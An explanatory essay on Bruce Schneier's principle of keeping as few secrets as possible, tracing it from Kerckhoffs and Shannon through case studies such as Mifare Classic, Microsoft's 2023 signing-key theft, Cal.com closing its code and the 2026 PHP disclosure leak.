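# Secrets are brittle: Bruce Schneier's principle of keeping as few secrets as possible

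## What Schneier argued and where the argument came from

Bruce Schneier is an American cryptographer and security writer, best known in the 1990s for the textbook *Applied Cryptography*. In May 2002, in a short essay called "Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity" in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, he proposed that the designers of any security system, from a computer network to an airport, should make it depend on as few secrets as possible. The essay started from a rule for military ciphers that was then almost 120 years old.

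### The rule for ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it. The scrambling procedure is the algorithm, and the key is a short secret value that the sender and the reader feed into it. In the cipher that Julius Caesar used, the algorithm is to move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. This algorithm is weak because a modern alphabet allows only 25 useful keys, and an eavesdropper can quickly try them all. A good algorithm has far too many keys to try and no shortcut to the right one, so two people can make their algorithm public and still write to each other in private.

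The French army of the early 1880s relied on codebooks, dictionaries that gave a number or a group of letters for each word or phrase. An enemy who got hold of a copy could read the army's messages. Auguste Kerckhoffs recalled in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883, that a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher during Napoleon's war in Spain, which helped the Spanish take back Mequinenza and Lerida.

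Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. It should be unbreakable in practice. It should need no secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Its users should be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The other three requirements were matters of convenience: the cipher had to suit the telegraph, be portable enough for one person to work, and be easy to use under pressure. Kerckhoffs reported that everyone accepted these last three but argued about the first three.

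The second requirement, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By "secret" Kerckhoffs meant the tables, dictionaries and machines, and he said explicitly that the word did not cover the key. He worried about how many people would hold this equipment. If an army wants all its commanders to write in cipher, it must give the equipment to many officers, and the enemy could capture a copy in any battle, however honest the officers are. An army with a secret method therefore had to restrict it to its commanders-in-chief, who least needed a system designed for everyone. Kerckhoffs expected the objection that no cipher with a known method could be completely unbreakable. He accepted that this was mathematically true but denied that it mattered in practice.

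Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, later built the same assumption into a formal theory. His 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined a cipher system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, one for each key. To send a message M, the sender picks a key i and transmits E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who also knows i, reverses the transformation. The enemy in this model knows the whole family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender picked. A family with a single member gives no secrecy, because the enemy has nothing left to guess. Cryptographers call this assumption Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system".

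Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which cipher is in use. Real codebreakers often do not, but he called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since the enemy will find out sooner or later. He also replied that an unknown cipher can be treated as part of the key. If the codebreaker cannot tell which of three types of cipher produced a message, the type can count as the first part of the key and the ordinary key as the second. A secret algorithm therefore does add something, but in this example it adds only a choice among three, which is a very small key.

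The standard is hard to meet, because a huge number of possible keys does not make a weak algorithm secure. If a cipher replaces every letter of the alphabet with an arbitrary substitute, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, yet Shannon estimated that about 50 intercepted letters usually leave only one plausible message.

### From ciphers to everything else

Schneier builds on Shannon's argument. If an algorithm has to stay secret for the system to be safe, then "it is really part of the key", and its owners should guard it as they guard the key. Relying on a secret algorithm has several drawbacks. The enemy may get hold of it. Groups of users who want separate communications networks will need separate algorithms as well as separate keys. Having more to keep secret also makes the system more fragile.

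Schneier argues, as a corollary of Kerckhoffs's principle, that if the loss of any one secret breaks a system, then a system with fewer secrets is more secure. An example that is not in the essay shows how fast the risk grows. If each secret independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year, a system that depends on one secret has a 2 percent chance of failing that year. With ten secrets the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and with thirty it is about 45 percent.

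The "if" matters because the argument holds for secrets that can each break the system alone. Charles Mann, who profiled Schneier in *Homeland Insecurity* (*The Atlantic*, September 2002), watched him enter an operations centre of Counterpane, the network-monitoring company Schneier had co-founded. Getting in took a PIN, a chip on a key ring and a palm that matched the one on file, so an intruder who learned only the PIN could not enter. When an attacker needs every item, an extra secret makes the system stronger. Two secrets with a 2 percent risk each give a joint risk of 0.04 percent, if the leaks are independent. Elsewhere in his essay, Schneier drops the condition and writes that fewer secrets mean more security, which claims too much.

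Schneier argues that an airline has dozens of secrets, including how to get onto the tarmac and into the cockpit, the design of the cockpit door, the screening procedures for passengers and luggage, the exact settings of the bomb-sniffing equipment, and the autopilot software. One group of people knows how the door was reinforced, another programmed the screening criteria into the reservation system, and an attacker can get secrets from any of them. A cipher's designer can use mathematics to compress everything that must stay secret into one key, but nobody knows how to do that for an airline. Schneier concludes that airline security is inherently fragile, and that securing an airline is harder than securing a cipher, though still possible.

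In *Homeland Insecurity*, Schneier singles out two measures against hijacking as sensible: a reinforced cockpit door and passengers who fight back. Mann points out that both do well by Kerckhoffs's standard, because a hijacker gains nothing by knowing in advance that the passengers will resist. So an airline cannot get down to one secret, but it can rely more on defences that work even when everybody knows about them.

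Secrecy also comes in degrees, as two more examples in the essay show. An army that lays land mines must hide their exact positions, which are part of the "key". Its method for choosing the positions matters less, though Schneier allows that hiding the method could add some security. On a company network with a firewall, which blocks unwanted traffic, and an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm when traffic looks like an attack, the exact settings of these devices need the most secrecy. Their location on the network needs less, and their brand less again. The settings would show an attacker what will get through, whereas knowing the brand would mainly help the attacker find the right manual.

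Schneier therefore offers the guideline "minimize the number of secrets in your security system," though he admits that it is not always obvious which secrets a system really needs.

### Depending on a secret and publishing the rest

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works. Cryptographers use the phrase as an insult. The post *Security by Obscurity*, on the blog Freedom to Tinker, explains that the aim is to be careful about which secrets one relies on, not to make everything public, as people outside the field sometimes assume. Avoiding secrecy altogether is almost never feasible. The post gives the example of a troopship crossing an ocean, whose route the navy has to hide because encryption can't protect a ship.

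Schneier separates the decision about whether security should depend on a given secret from the decision about whether to publish something whose disclosure would not harm the system. Kerckhoffs's principle settles the first for ciphers but does not settle the second. The US National Security Agency (NSA) historically did not publish its cryptographic designs, although its ciphers did not need the secrecy. Schneier attributes this to the agency not wanting to give its expertise to Cold War enemies. On his account, an outsider who saw only that the agency published nothing could easily have wrongly accused it of security through obscurity. Schneier thinks whether publication is worthwhile depends on who is able to check the design and who else might use it.

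Schneier's essay understates Kerckhoffs's case for openness. Schneier remarks that publication had little to offer in Kerckhoffs's day, when there was no large community of cryptographers to criticise a design. But Kerckhoffs wanted openness as a way to train his own side, which did not require outside reviewers. His 1883 article argued that the army should accept only a method that its schools could teach openly, that students could share with anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished. Officers who had learned to break ciphers would then stop making the mistakes that give away the key.

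### "Fragile", "brittle" and "replaceable"

Schneier's 2002 essay uses "fragile", with "robust" as its opposite, and never uses "brittle", the word people now attach to this argument. Mann introduced "brittle" four months later in *Homeland Insecurity*, borrowing it from engineering along with "ductile", which describes things that stretch and sag before they break. The often-repeated line that secrecy is "a prime cause of brittleness" is Mann's paraphrase of Schneier. Mann also reported that Schneier had called brittleness an inherent property of airline security, although the word in the 2002 essay is "fragility".

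The new word shifted the emphasis from how likely a system is to fail to how badly it fails. Mann's example was an incident at Seattle's airport a couple of months after the September 11 attacks. A concession worker ran through a metal detector and disappeared onto the subway between the terminals, and the authorities had to empty every terminal and screen everyone again. A button to stop the subway would have contained the damage.

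Schneier soon took up the word. Chapter 9 of his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* is titled "Brittleness Makes for Bad Security", according to the review *Beyond Fear into Reason* (2004). In Scott Berinato's interview *Bruce Schneier*, which *CSO* magazine ran to coincide with the book, Schneier defined brittle systems as those that "fail easily, completely and catastrophically", like a house of cards. Resilient systems stay secure when one defence fails because others back it up.

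Berinato had asked about a graduate student who mapped US telecommunications infrastructure, largely from public information. A group of chief information officers who saw the work demanded that the student hand over the laptop to the authorities. Schneier thought that securing the network would have been resilient, while hiding its weaknesses instead of fixing them was brittle. Once the secret was out, the security would be gone for good, and attackers could collect the same public information as the student.

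Having few secrets does not make a system resilient, however. *Homeland Insecurity* describes the case of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected gangster who kept an incriminating file under strong encryption. In 1999 FBI agents installed a device that recorded what Scarfo typed, and they used the captured passphrase to read the file. The cipher was sound and relied on a single secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, but once the agents had that secret, nothing else protected the file.

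Changing a secret after a loss like that helps protect at least whatever the thief has not yet read. The 2002 essay does not argue that secrets should be changeable; its nearest point is a complaint about having to change algorithms as well as keys. Schneier came closer in conversation with Mann, observing that a bank can replace a stolen card number but nobody can replace a stolen thumbprint. *Beyond Fear* made the argument explicit a year later, counting secrets that are difficult to change among the brittle ones. In October 2004, *The Non-Security of Secrecy* applied the same point to ciphers, arguing that keys work well as secrets partly because they are easy to change.

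Kerckhoffs anticipated Schneier's argument in 1883, when his third requirement called for a key that correspondents could change at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think modern readers often forget this clause. Petitcolas (2023), in the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the second and third requirements together as a rule that any security system should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace. Kerckhoffs was more cautious about replacement. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but wrote that an army would be wrong to count on changing them amid the upheavals of a long campaign.

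## Listing a system's secrets and judging what each leak would cost

Nobody can cut down a system's secrets without knowing what they are, so the first step is to write down everything whose disclosure would weaken the system. Passwords and keys belong on the list, but so do things that people rarely think of as secrets, such as a guard's routine. The owner then asks four questions about each item: who knows it, what a leak would break, whether anyone would notice the leak, and how long replacement would take. For an imaginary office building, the answers might look like this:

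| Secret | Who knows it | What a leak would break | Would anyone notice? | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm code | Ten employees | The alarm, but not the locks | Probably not | Minutes |
| Shape of the master key | The owner, the caretaker and a locksmith | Every lock in the building | Not if the thief copied the key and put it back | Weeks, because every lock has to change |
| Times of the guard's rounds | The guards, and anyone who watches for a week | The guard's chance of surprising a burglar | No | A day |
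| Director's fingerprint, which opens the safe | Anyone who picks up a glass the director has used | The safe, and anything else the same finger opens | No | Never |

The guard's rounds and the fingerprint are barely secret, since outsiders can learn both without breaking in. The owner would do better to vary the rounds and put a combination lock on the safe. The master key deserves the most protection, because a copy opens everything and replacing the locks takes weeks.

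The US standards agency NIST gives similar advice for cryptographic keys in its draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025). It advises organisations to write a recovery plan that covers whom to notify, how to issue new keys, and where all the existing keys are. NIST considers an undetected leak the worst kind, and warns that some keys are very expensive to replace. For example, a root certificate authority vouches for other people's keys with its signature. If its own signing key leaks, everyone who relies on it has to install a new one, so NIST thinks elaborate precautions may be justified.

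### What makes a good secret

Keys are short, easy to transfer and easy to change, which Schneier's 2004 essay counted in their favour. Two people who suspect that someone has their key can agree on another the same afternoon. Algorithms, by contrast, "make terrible secrets". Schneier did not explain why, but an algorithm does badly on all three counts. It is much longer than a key, every device that runs it contains a copy, and changing it means writing new software or making new chips.

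Schneier went too far in the same essay when he claimed that security can't be recovered once secrecy is lost. That is roughly true of an algorithm built into millions of chips, but changing a stolen key restores security for anything encrypted afterward. As NIST points out, though, the thief can still read everything the owner ever encrypted with the old key, including messages from before the theft.

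Schneier told Mann that nobody can replace a stolen thumbprint. Two members of Congress had just proposed putting chips that store physical measurements, such as fingerprints, in driver's licences. They suggested using the same licences for banking, credit and voter registration. Schneier warned that whoever stole a thumbprint could then use the victim's credit, open their medical records and start their car.

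Thumbprints are also easy to steal. *Homeland Insecurity* describes how reporters from the German magazine *c't* fooled a fingerprint reader with supplies from a hobby shop. They dusted a user's leftover print with graphite powder, lifted it with adhesive tape and pressed the tape onto the reader. A fingerprint can still be useful as one check among several, as long as the system would stay secure if someone copied it.

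### How the risks add up

If a system fails when any one of its n secrets leaks, and each secret leaks independently with probability p per year, the yearly chance of failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 percent, for example, the chance is 9.6 percent with five secrets and 33 percent with twenty. If the system instead has two layered secrets and an attacker needs both, the chance is 0.04 percent.

In practice, leaks are often not independent, because one administrator may know several secrets or one server may store them. Suppose half of the risk is shared, so each year there is a 1 percent chance of a break-in that reveals every secret, and each secret also has its own 1 percent chance of leaking. The table compares this case with the two extremes.

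| Chance of failure in a year | Independent leaks | Half the risk shared | All secrets leak together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty secrets, any one fatal | 33% | 19% | 2% |
| Two secrets, attacker needs both | 0.04% | 1% | 2% |

Correlation between leaks reduces the risk for a system with many fatal secrets, because the leaks fall in fewer years. But it makes layered secrets much less protective. Even if only half of the risk is shared, the two-secret system is about 25 times as likely to fail as it would be if the leaks were independent.

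A theft in March 2022 hit the Ronin bridge, a service the game company Sky Mavis ran for moving cryptocurrency between two networks. A withdrawal needed approval from five of nine keys. If each key had an independent 2 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of a thief getting five or more that year would be about 1 in 2.7 million. But Sky Mavis held four of the nine. According to its *Back to Building* (2022), a separate organisation, the Axie DAO, held a fifth key and had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

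The attackers tricked one employee, got into the company's systems and could then produce all five signatures. They took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis did not properly track large withdrawals and did not notice the theft for six days. An inventory of secrets has to list everyone who can use each one, including people with old permissions, because a list of official key holders would have missed this problem.

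The time it takes to replace a secret can matter more than the number of secrets. If two secrets each have a 2 percent yearly chance of leaking, and the owner can replace the first in a day but needs three years to replace the second, then on average the first leaves the system exposed for about half an hour a year and the second for about 22 days. Twenty secrets like the first would leave it exposed for less than ten hours a year in total. A designer who cut those twenty down to one secret like the second would follow the guideline of keeping few secrets but leave the system exposed for longer.

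This calculation assumes that the owner notices the leak at once and that the harm grows steadily with time. A thief who needs only two transactions, as in the Ronin case, can do all the damage within the day. If nobody notices the leak, only a fixed replacement schedule limits how long the thief can use the secret. Changing a key every month gives a thief at most a month of access, unless the thief can steal the next key in the same way.

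### Mifare Classic, a secret that nobody could replace

Mifare Classic is a contactless card chip made by the Dutch company NXP. London used it in the Oyster card, many offices used it to open doors, and the Netherlands had spent about $2 billion on a national transit card that was going to use it. A card and a reader authenticate each other by proving that they know the same 48-bit key. NXP kept the cipher, Crypto-1, secret. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites an NXP estimate of about 200 million cards in use.

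An inventory would have listed two main secrets, the keys and the cipher. Operators could change the keys, but the cipher was built into the circuitry of every card and reader, so replacing it meant replacing the hardware. Every passenger also carried a copy of the cipher. NXP was relying on the chip being too expensive to take apart and read.

Recovering the Mifare card's secret cipher turned out to be cheap. *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, by Nohl, Evans and colleagues, describes the method. The team dissolved the plastic card in acetone, polished away the chip's layers and photographed each one through an ordinary microscope. The chip had several thousand logic gates, the small circuits that do its calculations, but only about 70 types. Once the team had identified an example of each type, software found the other copies. The team then traced the wiring in the corner that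 held the cipher, and worked out the missing details by watching a card and a reader communicate. Karsten Nohl and two colleagues announced the result at a hacker conference on 28 December 2007, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008).

Anyone who knew the cipher could search for a card's key. The attacker records two exchanges between a card and a reader, then tries keys until one reproduces both. A 48-bit key has 2⁴⁸ possible values, about 281 trillion. A computer making a billion tries a second would test them all in a little over three days, and on average would find the right one in half that time. *New $2B Dutch Transport Card is Insecure*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), estimated that the search would take days or weeks. Nohl and colleagues could try every key in under 50 minutes with 64 programmable chips, a setup that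 Nohl (2008) priced at $100,000.

Garcia's team at Radboud University in Nijmegen soon made searching for keys unnecessary. They worked out the cipher without opening a chip, using a device costing about €40 that imitated cards so they could study how readers responded. The cipher was so weak that an ordinary computer could calculate a key in less than a second from one or two attempts to log in to a reader. The attack worked on both the London and Dutch systems. The team concluded that keeping a design secret leaves the system less well vetted and prone to mistakes.

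A published cipher with a 128-bit key would have been much harder to break. The usual choice is AES, which the US government selected in an open process. Its 128-bit version has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and at a billion tries a second a full search would take about 10²² years. The AES algorithm is public, so an attacker would gain nothing by taking the chip apart to find it. The designers would still have needed to choose keys at random and protect them inside the chip.

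NXP had a reason for its choice. The cryptography on a Mifare Classic chip takes up about 400 gates, while the smallest AES design that Nohl's team knew of needed 3,400. The chip sold for about half a euro, and cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much. The cipher also stayed out of public view for about 14 years. Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run, but 14 years is a long time for a consumer product. By then, however, transit systems and offices around the world had come to depend on the chip. No one can be sure that the cipher stayed secret for the whole period, either. Schneier noted in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (2008) that a Chinese company was already selling a compatible chip.

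The damage depended on what else protected each system. Transit operators kept central records of journeys and could look for fraud, and London's operator promised to turn off cloned cards within 24 hours. Schneier pointed out that turning off a card would hurt the legitimate passenger more than the thief. He thought the flaw was far more serious for organisations that used the chip to open doors.

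### Microsoft's signing key, a secret that nobody did replace

In 2023 hackers read the email of senior US officials with the help of a single stolen key. When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that the email service accepts if it carries a valid signature. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens for other people's accounts. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes how a hacking group with ties to China did this.

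Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It changed business account keys automatically, but staff changed consumer account keys by hand, and rarely. After one of these manual changes contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped making them. It had no system to warn staff about old keys, so the 2016 key still worked more than two years after its planned retirement. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, the business email service accepted it too.

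The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in June 2023, because it had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but by March 2024 it did not know how or when they got it.

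This key was a good secret by Schneier's 2004 criteria because it was short, Microsoft needed very few like it, and Microsoft cancelled it within about ten days of the State Department's warning. But being able to change the key in days did little good while Microsoft was afraid to change it. A better test of replacement time is when someone last replaced the secret and what went wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing its keys by hand, automated the process, or set up alerts for old keys. The Board recommended replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month.

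The Board also recommended giving each customer a separate key, so that no single key can break the whole system, although this seems to contradict the rule about minimizing secrets. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and each key has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year. A single shared key would expose all 1,000 customers about once every fifty years, while separate keys that leak independently would expose about 20 customers every year. The long-run average is the same, but separate keys make it extremely unlikely that everyone is exposed at once.

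The Board also recommended that providers record every token they issue in a database and reject any token not in it. A thief with the signing key could still forge a signature, but the forged token would not match any record. Google had already rebuilt much of its login system this way after an attack in 2009.

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, which are designed to use a key without releasing it, and that it now replaced the keys automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) describes further protections, including moving the signing systems to more isolated machines. By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts.

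## Deciding what to publish and what to keep hidden

An inventory usually turns up some items that do not need to be secret, because an attacker would gain little from learning them. The owner can publish these items or keep them hidden. In his 2002 essay, Schneier gives two conditions for deciding which to do, both drawn from experience with ciphers.

### Two conditions for publishing

Schneier argued that publication works well in cryptography because many people are able and willing to criticise a cipher, and because others on the same side also have to build ciphers and can learn from the mistakes. He thought almost all ciphers were insecure, which made criticism very useful. Every secretly developed cipher he could think of, including the NSA's Skipjack algorithm and Clipper protocol, had turned out to have flaws once outsiders saw it.

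He then applied the conditions to two other systems. One was a panic button in an airliner's cockpit. Even if knowing the design would not help a hijacker, Schneier would publish it only if there were a public community of professionals who could criticise it, because otherwise he saw no point.

Missile guidance algorithms fail the other condition, because few people on the government's side could use them, while potential enemies could. Schneier would therefore keep them classified and show them only to people who should know. Limited disclosure might also suit the panic button, since pilots and aircraft engineers could review the design under a confidentiality agreement.

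The conditions do not determine whether to publish when a community of critics exists and publication would help both attackers and many people on the owner's side. Schneier calls this a trade-off and leaves the decision to the owner. He faced such a case himself the following year.

### The locksmiths' secret

In early 2003 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a paper on master-keyed locks, where each tenant's key opens one office and the janitor's key opens all of them. Blaze showed that anyone with one office key and access to its lock could make a master key. Locksmiths had known this for more than a century without telling the public, and some people thought Blaze had mainly helped burglars.

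Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, defended the paper. Criminals had passed the trick around just as locksmiths had, he argued, and in 1994 a thief made a master key to a hotel's safe-deposit boxes and stole $1.5 million in jewels. Because customers did not know about the trick, few bought the existing locks that resist it. Had they known, some might have given up master keys altogether.

This is a good argument for telling the next customer, but a weaker one for telling owners whose buildings already have the vulnerable locks. As with the Mifare Classic chip, the only repair is to replace the hardware, and burglars can read the paper long before every lock is replaced. Schneier's other example raises the same problem. A researcher published attack code for a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and Microsoft offered a fix, but six months later the SQL Slammer worm used the flaw to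 disrupt Seattle's emergency phone network and many of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines. Schneier replied that software companies used to deny their flaws and leave them unfixed until researchers began to publish them routinely. That may justify routine publication overall, even though it probably made some attacks easier.

### Obscurity as an extra layer

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped to popularise the phrase "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s and later complained that people misused it. In *Security Through Obscurity*, a post for CERIAS, the university's security research centre, he points out that defenders want to make attacks harder and easier to notice. Hiding how a system works does both, because an attacker has to probe the system to learn about it, which can set off an alarm. Spafford added that most systems contain undiscovered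 flaws, and that the obscurity of those flaws is protecting people now.

Spafford also wrote that a system's owner can't expect to keep a flaw secret indefinitely once someone has found it, so obscurity should never be the main protection. This limit on obscurity brings his position close to Schneier's.

But hiding a design also makes more work for honest researchers, a drawback that Spafford's argument leaves out. How much this matters depends on whether any researchers are looking for flaws. The security writer Simson Garfinkel commented under the post that open code is safer only if people take the time to audit it, find the flaws and get them fixed.

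The legal scholar Peter Swire made a broader objection in 2004, asking when disclosure helps attackers more than it helps defenders. His paper starts from two contradictory clichés. Security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships (quoted by nasdrovisky, 2004, in the mailing-list post *Re: New paper on Security and Obscurity*).

The two sayings fit different situations. A ship's route is useful to a submarine captain only until the voyage ends, and outsiders who learned it could not make the ship safer. Attackers can try to break a widely sold program again and again, tell each other what worked, and reuse the attack on every copy. The program's secrets therefore lose their value faster, and outsiders who find a flaw can help to fix all the copies at once. Schneier's second condition, about who else could use the information,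 already covers part of this difference. An owner should also ask how many times an attacker can try and how long the information will stay useful.

### A model of who goes looking

In October 2026 the economist In-Uck Park and the computer scientist Sunoo Park published what they describe as the first game-theoretic model of security by obscurity. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* treats the search for flaws as a contest between honest researchers, who report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and criminals, who exploit or sell them.

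Each player chooses one system to examine. Examining an open system is free, and examining a closed one costs an amount k. "Open" covers more than published code: good documentation, payments for reported flaws and a promise not to sue researchers all lower the cost. The first player to find a flaw wins. If n players examine the same system, player i wins with probability

pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / (w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)),

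where s is a player's skill and w is a weight that rises with skill. Three players with weights of 1, 1 and 2 would win 25, 25 and 50 percent of the time. Honest players and criminals are equally skilled on average, but criminals usually gain more from winning. Park and Park base this on interviews with researchers, one of whom described the money on offer for a flaw as life-changing.

A player who values winning at V picks the closed system if V × (p_closed − p_open) is greater than the entry cost k. Suppose the closed system costs 1 to examine, and a player has an 80 percent chance of winning there, because few others are looking, against 40 percent in the open system. A criminal who values a flaw at 4 can expect an average of 4 × 0.8 − 1 = 2.2 from the closed system and 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from the open one, so the criminal chooses the closed system. An honest researcher who values it at 2 can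 expect 0.6 from the closed system and 0.8 from the open one, so the researcher chooses the open system. The entry cost deters people with less to gain, who tend to be the honest ones.

Park and Park prove that when a closed system has a winner, that winner is more likely to be a criminal than the winner of an open system. The closed system may still be safer, though, if nobody examines it. In the simplest version of the model, with two players, a high enough cost can keep everyone away, and then obscurity works. But with many players, somebody almost always looks. If an average of five people examine a system, the chance that nobody does is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent. With enough players, criminals win closed systems more often than open ones overall, provided that very large rewards are more common among criminals. The result also holds when there are many systems of different value.

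How many players are enough depends on how much the two groups differ. Park and Park calculated cautious upper limits, assuming that one player in five is a criminal. In one of their middle settings, an average of 10 players is enough if winning is worth twice as much to the typical criminal as to the typical researcher. If it is worth only about 5 percent more, the number is 54, and in the most demanding setting it is 4,303. A popular web server easily attracts that much attention, but a small firm's in-house stock-keeping program may not, and under the model its owner then has no reason to publish it.

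The proof also assumes that at least some honest researchers, however few, can examine an open system without effort. If everyone has to spend even a little effort, then as the number of players grows and each one's chance of winning shrinks, only those with the most to gain keep looking at either kind of system. Open and closed systems then attract the same mix of players, and the advantage of openness can disappear. Reading code takes time, so this is a strong assumption. Park and Park defend it by noting that people often find flaws by accident. They expect the result to hold if the effort is small and the number of players is realistic, but they have not proved this.

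Nobody has tested the model on real systems. Park and Park know of no rigorous field study of the question, and one would be hard to do because no one can observe how a closed system would have fared if it had been open. The model shows that the traditional case against obscurity is coherent under plausible assumptions, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is. It also ends at discovery and assumes that an honest researcher's report leads to a fix.

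### Cal.com closes its code

On 14 April 2026, Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, stopped publishing its source code after five years of doing so. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet explained that finding a flaw used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, but AI can now scan an entire codebase. He compared open source to handing attackers the blueprints to a vault. The company had tried several AI security products, but each found different flaws, so it could not tell when its code was safe. It released a separate open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

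Pumfleet, Cal.com's chief executive, added a stronger reason at a conference in May. Anthropic was limiting access to Mythos, a model that had found serious flaws in well-known software. Cal.com did not have access, so Pumfleet could not check his own code with a tool that might be able to break it. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, was more optimistic in the same discussion, which he transcribed on his blog in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026). He said that most software has never had a security review and that AI can now review every change, so software should become harder to attack if its makers make the effort. He advised people who can't afford the best AI review to keep their programs off the public internet.

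The most common reply to Cal.com was that keeping source code secret no longer hides much. FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree* cites a test in which an AI model received only the machine code of a 1986 Apple program. The model worked out what the program did, added explanations, and found a subtle bug. This matters to companies that ship software to customers, because every customer has a copy to analyse.

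It is a weaker reply to Cal.com, which runs its main product on its own servers. As readers pointed out under Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, a company that does this need not give anyone the compiled program. An attacker then has to probe the service from outside, which is slower and easier to notice, as Spafford argued. The old code is a bigger problem, because anyone could copy it during those five years and can still read any flaw that the company carried over into its private version. Pumfleet said that Cal.com had rewritten core parts, including login and data handling, but an attacker can start with the rest.

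Closing the code probably gave Cal.com some time. Whether its customers are safer depends on how it uses that time, and Pumfleet told the press that the company wants to do scheduling and not cybersecurity, which is not encouraging. Cal.com also gave up the free help of outsiders when it closed the code. It could regain some of that help without publishing anything by paying people who report flaws and promising not to sue them. In Park and Park's terms, this would make the system more open.

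### Coordinated disclosure and the PHP leak

Even people who favour publishing flaws usually accept a short period of secrecy first. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports the flaw to the product's maker, the maker prepares a fix, and everyone publishes on an agreed date. Until then, the flaw is a secret whose leak alone can compromise the system, and often many people have to know it.

PHP's developers faced this decision in October 2026, when the language, which runs about 70 percent of websites, had two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes one of them. If a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

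PHP's code is public, and Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had been in it for more than ten years. An outside audit found the problem in 2024. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix stalled repeatedly because the developers could not agree on one that would not break other software, and because nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Openness had led to the discovery of the problem but not to its repair, which Park and Park's model takes for granted. The work became urgent in 2026, when the security firm Calif built a working attack while auditing PHP in a programme run by OpenAI.

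The fix then had to reach many people at once. The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which must package each new version. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the team also told firewall companies, so they could block attacks on sites that were slow to update. Close to 100 vendors knew the secret. If each independently had just a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one would was 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

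The secret came out in several ways. On Friday 16 October, one of the researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secured software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard says it found the flaw on its own that night by giving an AI model a basic request to look for serious vulnerabilities (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*). It received the full details the next day. On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' reference numbers and the range of affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). The user later said they had not known about any restriction (Tom's Hardware, *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

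Chainguard published repaired versions at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time of 14:00. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said other vendors had confirmed real attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, denied this and said people had only been probing. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which is compatible with Adermann's version if none of them succeeded. Barnes thought Chainguard was wrong to go ahead alone while other distributors were still packaging the fix. Early release was risky because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one, and AI has made this much faster.

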